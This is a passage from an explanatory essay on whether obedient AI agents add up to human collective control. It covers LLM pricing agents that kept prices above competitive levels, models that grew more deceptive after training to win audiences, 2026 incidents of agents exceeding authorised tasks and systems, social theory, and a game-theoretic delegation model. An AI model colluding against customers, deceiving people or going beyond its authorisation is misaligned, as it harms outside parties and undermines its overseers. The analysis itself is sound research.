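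The agents followed their prompts and tried to score points. However, they did not represent people with different interests, and nobody is worse off if a group prefers M. The experiment shows that tests of single agents can miss a property of the group. It does not show whether obedient agents would develop conventions that their principals objected to.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

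In the pricing experiments, the agents do act for different owners. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market with two firms, each of which left its prices to a language model. Both firms' products cost 1 unit of money to make, and customers regard them as similar but not identical. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

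q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units in each period. Its sales fall as its own price rises and increase as its rival's price rises, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22 | 22 |
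| 1.925 | 1.925 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.65 | 1.925 | 41 | 19 |

The competitive price is 1.473, because at that price neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The firms would like both to charge that price, but each is tempted to undercut the other, as in the last row. Customers prefer the competitive price, at which they buy about 94 units in total, compared with 73 at the monopoly price.

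The agents did not know the formula and could not communicate. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not suggest cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, using GPT-4. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to the monopoly level and to higher prices than the version that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

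To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than before. The agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a rival did, which makes undercutting less attractive. Fish and colleagues report that the main findings still hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce, instead of setting prices, and divided the market between them.

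These results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that stressed profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, 29% ended above the competitive price.

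In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and all customers buy from the cheaper firm. In theory this drives the price almost to cost, and most ordinary pricing algorithms do end up there, although some need millions of periods. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set one price every period kept prices high. Models that saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When different kinds of agent competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly charged slightly less, which left both prices well above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who examine only an agent's model and its instructions will miss part of what determines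 prices.

Each pricing agent obeyed its firm, which wanted profit and got it. The customers, who had no agent in the experiment, paid for that profit. Hammond and his co-authors would call this collusion, though Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because it has a specific meaning in competition law. The experiment is a clear case of obedient systems taking away a benefit that a market normally gives outsiders, but a weaker case of people losing control, because either owner could have ordered a price cut at any time and the agent would have made it.

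Garra also tested three ways the state could intervene. Adding a regulator's warning to the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for that market. The more effective remedies changed the incentives or the participants without changing the agents' loyalty to their firms.

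Such rules work only if someone is accountable for what the agents do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who told competition lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

### Models that compete for an audience

The agents were less obedient in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news events. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

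Training made the models somewhat more persuasive. In sales, for instance, the trained Llama model beat the original in about 56% of contests. Real people shown pairs of product descriptions also preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

The models also became less honest. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in the two models' output and found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and content. Disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts rose the most, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In one case the model turned a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing into a claim of 80. False claims in the Llama model's sales pitches rose less, from 2.3% to 2.6% with the second method. Only disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell, from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the model had become better at winning over the audience.

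El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so a model that invented a product's material or a death toll was disobeying. For a seller who wanted honest pitches that sold well, the trained model would no longer be fully aligned. The experiment is therefore not an instance of the composition inference, which begins with systems that do what their principals want. It suggests that competition may make such systems harder to build, because a company that trains its AI on whatever wins customers may end up with one that ignores its other instructions. If the seller didn't mind lying, however, the same model would be serving its principal by deceiving buyers.

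In incidents in 2026, AI agents under test went beyond the tasks and systems that their developers had authorised. These were also failures of obedience, so they count against the premise that AI systems do what their principals want. They do not test whether humanity would stay in control if AI systems did obey.

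## Outcomes that no participant chose

Almost nobody trading on 6 May 2010 wanted prices to collapse, and none of the households in Schelling's segregation model wanted a divided street. Philosophers and social theorists described outcomes like these for two centuries before anyone could simulate them. Some also tried to explain what causes them, and their explanations make it possible to ask how many such outcomes would disappear if every AI system were capable and obeyed its principal.

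### From Ferguson to Boudon

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), doubted the stories that Romulus planned Rome's government and Lycurgus planned Sparta's. He wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". People deal with immediate inconveniences, he argued, and anyone who makes plans for others meets resistance from everyone who has their own.

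Ferguson did not think the results were always good. The first man to claim a field and plan to leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. The first man to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy and arrogant people would later exploit. Ferguson also observed that communities often adopt a new form of government under the old names. Kulveit's example of officials who still collect customs in the king's name describes such a change.

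In a letter to Joseph Bloch (*Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*), Friedrich Engels wrote that history results from conflicts between many individual wills, which combine like forces in physics into "something that no one willed". Suppose one person pulls a cart east with a force of 3 and another pulls it north with a force of 4. The combined force is 5, and it points 53 degrees north of east, a direction neither of them wanted.

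Engels added that individual wills still count, because each contributes to the result. In the terms used earlier, he thought people had individual say but not collective control. His comparison also suggests what obedient AI might change. If AI tripled both pulls, to 9 and 12, the combined force would be 15 but would point in the same direction. If it tripled only the eastward pull, the cart would head 24 degrees north of east, much closer to the direction the person pulling east wanted. The two people could also stop and agree on a direction, which the comparison leaves out. Engels wrote that history had worked like a natural process "hitherto", which leaves open that people might one day do better.

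The economist Friedrich Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, was more impressed by how well undesigned arrangements can work. He contrasted an *organisation*, such as a firm, which somebody arranges according to a plan, with a *spontaneous order*, such as language, money or the market, which forms as people adjust to one another while following general rules. A chemist cannot build a crystal molecule by molecule, but can create the conditions in which one will grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells another of his examples, in which people walking through a wood each take the easiest route. Each walker makes the route slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. Hayek later borrowed Ferguson's phrase for the title of an essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967). In it he blamed the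 ancient Greeks for dividing everything into the natural and the artificial, a division that leaves out things like the path.

In the 1970s the French sociologist Raymond Boudon gave the name *perverse effects* to unwelcome outcomes that no participant chose. He also called them composition effects, according to Cristiano's *Males involuntarios* (2001). One example was the growth of education in rich countries. Suppose 100 school-leavers compete for 20 good jobs, and employers choose those with the most schooling. At first 20 of them stay at school until 18 and get the jobs, while the rest leave at 16. The state then makes it easier to stay on, and all 100 do. Employers can no longer tell the candidates apart by schooling, so they ask for a degree, and 20 people study until 21 to get the same 20 jobs. Boudon found that the growth of education had increased the schooling needed to get a good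 job without making society more equal.

Boudon's critics accepted the mechanism but thought it explained too little. Favre (1980), in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante*, objected that Boudon ignored how people came to be in such situations and what dispositions they brought to them. Cristiano objected that Boudon assumed people weigh costs and benefits consciously, when much of what they do is routine. Cristiano's objection might weaken if AI agents made more of the decisions, since an agent that compares every option for its principal is closer to Boudon's model of a person than most people are.

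### Merton's five sources

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why actions have results that the people acting did not expect. He was less interested in the separate actions of individuals than in those of organisations, which usually state their aims, so observers can compare these with the results. He listed five sources of unexpected results, and a capable and obedient AI would not affect them all in the same way.

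*Ignorance* is the most obvious source of such outcomes. Merton pointed out that some ignorance is sensible, because finding things out takes time that people need for other purposes. AI makes finding things out much faster, so it would remove a good deal of this ignorance, but it would do less about ignorance of what other people are about to do. For example, if two rival shops each have an excellent agent, and each agent secretly prepares a price cut for Monday, each owner will be surprised by the other's cut.

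*Error* covers mistakes in judging a situation, in reasoning about it and in carrying out a plan. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that whatever worked before will work again. AI could make such mistakes rarer but also more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each employ an analyst who gets one decision in ten wrong, independently of the others. On each decision, about 100 firms get it wrong. Now suppose all the firms use copies of a model that gets one decision in fifty wrong. Over fifty decisions, the number of mistakes falls from about 5,000 to 1,000, but all 1,000 firms make theirs on the same decision. Real copies would not agree this closely, since each would have different information, but any tendency to agree concentrates the mistakes.

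Merton's next source, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. Suppose a farmer's pumping for this year's crop will run her well dry in five years. An agent trying to do what she wants would warn her. If the pumping will instead dry up her neighbour's well, and she doesn't care, intent alignment gives the agent no reason to object, and its skill at finding water empties the well sooner. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in the choice an *externality*. Obedient AI would therefore weaken this source where the harm falls on the principal and strengthen it where the harm falls on others.

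People also act on *basic values* that they follow whatever the consequences. Merton took his example from the German sociologist Max Weber. Some Protestants worked hard and spent little because they thought their faith required it, and the wealth they accumulated then undermined their austerity. An obedient AI would do little to prevent unintended outcomes of this kind. It could warn a believer about the likely consequences, but she would have little use for the warning if she thinks duty settles the matter, and running her business well would only make her rich sooner.

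Finally, a public *prediction* can defeat itself by changing what people do. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which then helped to prevent the misery. A capable forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Suppose 900 people would visit a beach if they heard no forecast, and every two visitors in the forecast put one person off. A forecast of 900 then brings only 450 people, but a forecast of 600 brings 900 − 300 = 600, so it comes true. This works because everyone hears the same forecast. If a hundred assistants each advise their own users, each has to guess what the other ninety-nine are advising, and they may all change their advice at once. AI could therefore weaken or strengthen this source of unchosen outcomes. People may also be glad when a prediction defeats itself, as Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope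 theirs will.

All five sources explain why people fail to foresee a result. Merton's later work treated "unanticipated" and "unintended" as interchangeable, as many social scientists have done. But people can foresee a result without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, expects the side effects but doesn't want them. In his chapter *Unintended Consequences*, Elster avoids the confusion by using the term only for results that are both unintended and unforeseen. This excludes results that people foresee but don't intend, which pose the greatest difficulty for the composition inference.

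### Surprises, traps and disputes

Someone who says that nobody chose an outcome may have any of these in mind:

- A *surprise* is an outcome that nobody foresaw.
- A *trap* is an outcome that everybody foresaw and would have liked to avoid, but that nobody could prevent alone.
- A *dispute* is an outcome that some people wanted and others did not.

The households that saved more were surprised when their incomes fell, as were the drivers who all turned onto the same quiet lane and found it crowded. Elster called such results counterfinality, and capable AI is most useful for preventing them.

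Traps are harder to escape. When people at the front of an audience stand, the listeners behind them have to stand too. Foresight doesn't help these listeners, because they already have it, and an obedient AI would rightly tell them to stand. In a trap, collective control can fail even when every principal foresees the outcome, prefers the same alternative and has a capable AI that does what they want.

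A dispute can be worse than a trap for the people who lose. The world ruled by thirty owners of obedient AI is a dispute, and humanity lacks collective control there because a few people own all the capable systems. Anyone who defends the composition inference can answer that these systems should be spread more widely. That answer doesn't help with a trap, which can arise among people who all have equally good systems.

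Some foreseen and unwanted outcomes are not traps, because somebody could have prevented them. China introduced its one-child policy to slow population growth. Many families wanted a son, and by 2010 there were 118 boys born for every 100 girls. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reported in *Just One Child* (2008) that officials had foreseen the imbalance and forbidden scholars to discuss it. No official wanted too few girls, but the government accepted the imbalance when it could have changed the policy, and that counts as a choice when deciding who had control. Similarly, a government might foresee that replacing workers with AI will weaken its citizens' influence and go ahead for the sake of growth. If it could have stopped, the citizens have a dispute with their government, even if a minister later says that nobody intended the result.

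One way to tell traps from disputes is to ask each participant whether they would hold back if all the others did too. Everyone in a trap would say yes, but in a dispute at least one would say no because they prefer what is happening.

### When the lack of a choice is a complaint

An outcome is not bad just because no participant chose it, and many such outcomes are good. Nobody designed the English language or decided where the path through Hayek's wood should go. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described rich people who care only about their own luxuries but have to employ thousands of others to provide them, and so benefit society without meaning to. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are bad.

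Hayek's account of social order supports the composition inference, from agents that obey their principals to a good order overall, only with the bridging premise that people live under suitable rules and somebody can enforce them. Most people work to earn an income, he wrote, and this is enough to produce some kind of order, but not necessarily a good one. People also have to follow rules of morality and law. The authorities have to enforce some of these rules, because each person would gain by ignoring them even though everyone depends on others obeying them. Enforcement takes an organisation, usually the state. If AI agents earned the income on people's behalf, they would need such rules at least as much.

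He also gives a reason not to ask for too much control. Rule-makers can shape the general character of a spontaneous order but not its details, just as a chemist cannot decide where each molecule goes in a crystal. On this view, a society would lose control if people could no longer change the rules under which bakers compete, or if changing them no longer had any effect, but not merely because nobody set the price of a particular loaf.

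A critic who argues that obedient AI could produce an outcome nobody chose still has to show that the outcome is bad. Cristiano would reserve the term "perverse effects" for harmful results. He finds that a judgement of harm can rest on what the people affected want, on a theory of how a society ought to function, or on the moral values of whoever is judging. These standards can conflict. Most people dislike inflation, for example, but some economists deny that it is always a sign of trouble.

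People may choose to put up with a bad outcome, or be able to change it if they tried. The critic therefore also needs some reason to think that they would settle on something else and that they lack the means to do so, such as an enforceable law. For AI, the critic must also explain why obedient systems don't supply the missing means, or how they weaken the means people have now. Kulveit and colleagues attempt the second explanation, arguing that governments will listen less to citizens whose labour they no longer need. Without some such argument, the complaint would apply equally to the unplanned institutions of Ferguson's time.

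### The pace of AI development in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the industry was moving too fast, while their companies kept releasing more powerful models. This looks like a trap, and it is a useful test case because much of what the participants said and did is public.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported the reactions in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk,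 whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right".

NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned early that month and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, people from the AI laboratories, including some who had recently left, testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council...* (2026).

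Three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). These two powerful participants therefore seem to have preferred the fast pace, or at least to have objected to it less than to the proposed remedy.

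The companies that wanted a slower pace took some steps alone. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused more training in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then dropped plans to release a model in October. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

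These pauses show that a laboratory can stop for a while without being ruined. They are weaker evidence that any laboratory would slow down for the industry's sake, because a company whose systems have got out of hand has its own reasons to stop. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its rivals. A company trapped by competition would behave like this, but so would one that simply wanted to stay ahead.

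The supporters' statements don't settle the matter either, because endorsing a slower pace is easy and a slowdown might suit a company for commercial reasons. Anthropic's release of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay was not inconsistent, since pacing need not mean stopping. A binding agreement would be a better test, because a company that was in a trap should be willing to sign one if its rivals did too. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not provide this test. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which concern how each company checks its own work.

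On this evidence, participants disagree about the pace of AI development, so it is not an outcome that nobody chose. But some companies may still be stuck at a pace they don't want. Suppose five of six companies would rather slow down. If each of the five is willing to do so as long as the other four do, they can slow down without the sixth. If each insists that all five of its rivals slow down, the sixth company's refusal keeps all six at full speed, which only the sixth wants. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much of a lead each company would concede to a rival that kept going, and few have said how much.

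The case doesn't directly test what obedient AI would do, because people made most of these decisions, and AI agents' disobedience prompted several of them. OpenAI held back its October release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. If its systems had all obeyed, OpenAI would have had less reason of its own to stop. Any reason the companies share for slowing down, such as giving governments time to adapt, would have been just as strong, and no easier for one company to act on alone.

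## A formal model of agents acting for different people

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model a case in which machines make every decision and people only live with the results. The model was built to find out how well a group of people fares when each of them has an agent acting for them.

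A game specifies the players, the options open to each, and each player's *payoff* in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. A *delegation game* has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals, the people they act for. The agents make all the choices, and each agent's payoffs describe what it is trying to bring about. The principals make no choices, but their payoffs determine how good an outcome is. In this model, an agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks all outcomes, and gambles between them, as its principal does.

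Sourbut and colleagues predict what the agents will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. They judge the result by its *welfare*, which in their model is the average payoff.

### Two cars and two routes

In their opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both choose the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's. The table gives the first passenger's payoff and then the second's.

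| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes the motorway, the first gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If the second car takes the beach road, the first gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better either way, and the same is true for the second car, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would get 6 on one day and 2 on the next, an average of 4.

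Sourbut and colleagues gave their passengers different tastes from the cars. The first passenger gets a payoff of 4 when the first car takes the beach road and the second takes the motorway, but only 2 when both take the motorway. The second passenger also likes the former outcome best, with a payoff of 6. In this version, a first car that shared its passenger's tastes could have given both people their favourite outcome. Two passengers stuck in a traffic jam may therefore need a more obedient car, or their cars may already be perfectly obedient and they may need some way to take turns.

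### Four measures

To separate such causes, Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Two describe a single agent and two describe the group.

- *Individual alignment* (IA) is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- *Individual capability* (IC) is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment* (CA) is how closely the agents' preferences match one another's.
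- *Collective capability* (CC) is how well the agents avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own preferences.

Measuring alignment takes some care because the units of a payoff are arbitrary. Doubling all of a passenger's numbers, or adding 10 to each, changes nothing about what the passenger prefers. Sourbut and colleagues therefore first rescale every player's payoffs to a common form. In their worked example, they shift and shrink each player's numbers to run from −1 to 1. If vᵢ stands for agent *i*'s rescaled payoffs and v̂ᵢ for its principal's, then

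IAᵢ = 1 − ½ × distance(v̂ᵢ, vᵢ)

where the distance, in this example, is the biggest gap between the two in any outcome. Across the four outcomes of the original example, with the first car's choice named first (motorway–motorway, motorway–beach, beach–motorway, beach–beach), the first car's rescaled payoffs are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The biggest gap is 4/3, so individual alignment is ⅓. For the second car it is ⅚. When the passengers want exactly what the cars want, both figures are 1.

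An agent's individual capability (IC) is the fraction it achieves of the possible gain from its worst payoff to its best, given what the other agents do. If the other car is on the motorway, a car's average payoff can be anywhere from 2 to 3, depending on its own choice. A car that takes the motorway seven times out of ten averages 2.7, which is 70% of the way from 2 to 3, so its IC is 0.7.

Sourbut and colleagues measure collective alignment (CA) by comparing each agent's preferences with those of an imagined agent that cares only about the group's total. CA is 1 minus the average distance from the imagined agent's preferences, with more weight given to agents with stronger preferences. The two cars score ⅓ because they agree that sharing the beach road is the worst outcome but disagree about who should have the motorway.

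Collective capability compares what the agents achieve with what selfish play would give them. Let W be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, E their average in the worst equilibrium, and F their average in the worst outcome that their individual capabilities allow. Agents with collective capability CC achieve an average of at least

F + CC × (W − E)

For two cars that make no mistakes, W is 4 and both E and F are 3. CC is 0 if they both take the motorway every day and 1 if they always take turns. The definition covers any method of cooperating, including promises, conversation, social norms and institutions, but it doesn't explain where the ability to cooperate comes from.

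Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that for any combination of values, some game has those values. Perfect individual alignment is therefore compatible with no collective capability, which is a mathematical counterpart to the claim that the composition inference is invalid. This result is less of a discovery than it may seem, because they set out to design measures that could vary separately, and their theorems about welfare matter more.

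### Ten firms that end human review

A larger example shows how costly the gap can be. Ten insurance firms each have an AI that settles claims, and people review its decisions. All ten rely on a shared register of past claims. A firm that ends human review saves 3, but its AI's uncorrected mistakes get into the register and cost every firm 1, including the firm itself. Each firm has told its AI to maximize the firm's profit and to decide whether to keep the reviewers.

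| How many of the other nine firms end review | Firm's payoff if it keeps review | Firm's payoff if it ends review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Whatever the others do, ending review raises a firm's payoff by 3 and lowers it by 1, a net gain of 2. All ten AIs therefore end it, and each firm gets 3 − 10 = −7, when it would have had 0 if all ten had kept review. Every AI has done what its firm wanted, and none has made a mistake. A firm that brought its reviewers back alone would go from −7 to −9.

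*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a model of automation with the same structure. Firms in one industry decide how many workers to replace with AI. Each replacement saves the firm *s*, but the dismissed worker spends less on the industry's products, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. In a competitive market, all N firms share that loss equally, so the firm that dismissed the worker bears only ℓ/N. If every job is equally easy to automate, a firm that automates alone gains s − ℓ/N per job, but when all firms automate, each ends up with s − ℓ per job. With s = 3, ℓ = 10 and N = 10, these amounts are 2 and −7, the same as the insurers' figures.

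In this model, competition makes the result worse, although it usually protects people from firms. With three firms, each would bear a third of the loss, about 3.3, which is more than the saving, so none would automate. With four or more, every firm would replace all its workers, and both owners and workers would be worse off.

Foresight doesn't help either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm can see exactly how dismissals reduce sales, yet a firm's best choice is the same whatever it expects its rivals to do. Even if the firms all agreed that restraint would be better, none would have a reason to keep an unenforced promise. Of the six policies they examine, including a basic income and a tax on profits, only a tax on each automated job corrects the problem completely. The tax has to equal the loss that falls on the other firms, here 9.

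Their result depends on the dismissed workers losing income that nothing fully replaces. If the workers moved to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would benefit other firms, and firms would automate too little. The insurers' case also depends on an assumed cost. If mistakes in the register cost each firm 0.2 instead of 1, ending review everywhere would leave every firm 1 better off.

### Large losses with obedient agents

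The cars lost a quarter of the average payoff they could have had. Lemma 2 of Sourbut and colleagues concerns how bad such a loss can get. It states that, for any fraction short of the whole, some game with two agents and two options each has these features:

- Both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable.
- The game has only one equilibrium.
- The principals lose that fraction of the range between the worst payoffs and the best.

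The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. If both agents cooperate, each principal gets 0.99. If only one cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other gets 1. If neither cooperates, each principal gets 0.01. Whatever the other agent does, refusing to cooperate raises the payoff of an agent's own principal by 0.01 and lowers the other principal's by 0.99. Both agents therefore refuse, and each principal gets 0.01. Payoffs like these produce a loss of 98%.

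Lemma 4 shows that the loss can be just as large even when the players want almost the same thing. Its proof uses a Traveller's Dilemma. Suppose an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner's AI claims a whole number from 1 to 100. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, adds 2 for the owner whose AI made it, and deducts 1 from the other. If the claims are equal, each owner gets that amount.

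If both AIs claim 100, each owner gets 100. But an AI that expects the other to claim 100 does better by claiming 99, which gets its owner 99 + 2 = 101. The other AI, expecting 99, prefers 98, and so on down to 1. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 1, so each owner gets 1.

The owners' interests hardly conflict. Payoffs run from 0 to 101, but the two owners' payoffs never differ by more than 3, and both owners would much prefer high claims to low ones. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but so does the share of the payoff range that the owners lose.

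This loss depends on how strictly the agents insist on the best reply. If both AIs claim 100, each gets 100, while the best reply to the other's claim would get 101 and the worst would get 3. Each AI's individual capability is therefore about 0.99, and two such agents could secure 100 for each owner. But Sourbut and colleagues prove in another lemma that there are also games in which perfectly capable agents reach the best possible outcome, while agents that fall slightly short of the best replies can get stuck close to the worst one.

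### Where the loss comes from

Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on how much the principals lose. Let L be the highest average payoff the principals could have had minus the average they get. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(E − F) + (1 − CC) × (W − E)] + R

Each part has its own meaning:

- (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the loss from agents that want something different from their principals. The sum covers all *n* pairs, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. If every agent is perfectly aligned, this part is zero.
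- E − F is the loss from agents' individual mistakes. If every agent is perfectly capable, it is also zero.
- (1 − CC) × (W − E) is the loss from failing to cooperate. W − E is the gap between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, and 1 − CC is the part of the gap that the agents may fail to close.
- r converts the agents' units into the principals'.
- R is a remainder that allows for agents who, as a group, give some principals more weight than others. It disappears if all the agents have the same preferences, or if every agent's payoffs are on the same scale relative to its principal's.

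For the obedient cars, the first two losses and R are zero, r is 1 and CC is 0, so the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose. For the insurance firms, the limit is 0 − (−7) = 7, which is also exact. In other games the principals may lose less than the limit. Making agents obedient removes the first part of the formula, and making them competent removes the second. The third disappears only if the agents cooperate or selfish play does no harm in that game. In this model, the bridging premise of the composition inference amounts to the claim that one of these two conditions holds.

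The remainder R leaves room for a subtler problem. Suppose two sisters' assistants choose a holiday for them. The mountains are worth 10 to the elder sister and 1 to the younger, and the sea is worth 4 to the elder and 5 to the younger. The younger sister's assistant uses her preferences but multiplies every number by 3. The assistants cooperate perfectly and pick the option with the higher total on their own scales, which is the sea, with 4 + 15 = 19 against 10 + 3 = 13. On the sisters' own scales, the mountains have the higher total, with 11 against 9.

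Sourbut and colleagues prove that aligned, capable and cooperative agents always reach an outcome that nobody could improve for one principal without making another worse off. Which of these outcomes they reach depends on how much weight the agents give each principal. The weights could come from the principals' instructions, for example, or from how much each can produce with the available resources, and they need not be fair.

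A further result is that collective alignment limits how far the best attainable average can fall below an ideal in which everybody gets their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, the ideal is 6 and the best attainable average is 4. Better cooperation can't close this gap, because only one car can have the motorway to itself.

### Games with random payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues also generated games at random. They drew payoffs for the principals, adjusted them to set how much the principals agreed with one another, and then drew payoffs for the agents that matched their principals' to a chosen degree. In the main experiment, each game had about ten outcomes. They held three of the four measures at 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and generated 25 games at each step. For each game, they found the outcomes that agents with the given capabilities could reach and recorded the principals'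 average payoff.

The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment limited what the principals could get even though the other three measures were high. Sourbut and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to about a thousand outcomes and with the fixed measures at five levels from 0 to 1. The pattern held, but the limits from the theorem were looser in bigger games and when the fixed measures were low.

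These simulations check the mathematics and give little evidence about AI systems, because no agent in them learns, negotiates or decides anything. The program works out which outcomes fit the chosen values of the four measures. Random payoffs also don't show how common traps are in an economy, where rivals' payoffs have a definite structure.

A second experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. In 100 random games, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging a capability means comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and an observer may never see the alternatives. The measures are also independent, so a laboratory that tests its assistants one at a time learns nothing about how well they would cooperate. Likewise, someone who watches agents only when they cooperate learns nothing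 about how well they would act alone.

### Aligned with the operator or with everyone

The insurers' AIs have what Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call *direct alignment* but not *social alignment*. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, whatever it does to other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and take account of everyone it affects.

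They give an example of each failure. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out the applicants' race to avoid bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want the result. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people engaged. He finds out that it is making politics much more polarised, but leaves it unchanged. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

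The two kinds of alignment differ in how they treat externalities. *Aligned with Whom?* interprets Christiano's definition of intent alignment as mostly about direct alignment, so the composition inference starts from direct alignment.

Social alignment is hard to define precisely because people disagree. No voting method can always turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group, unless one person decides. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees. There is broad agreement that saving lives is good, for example, but not on many other choices.

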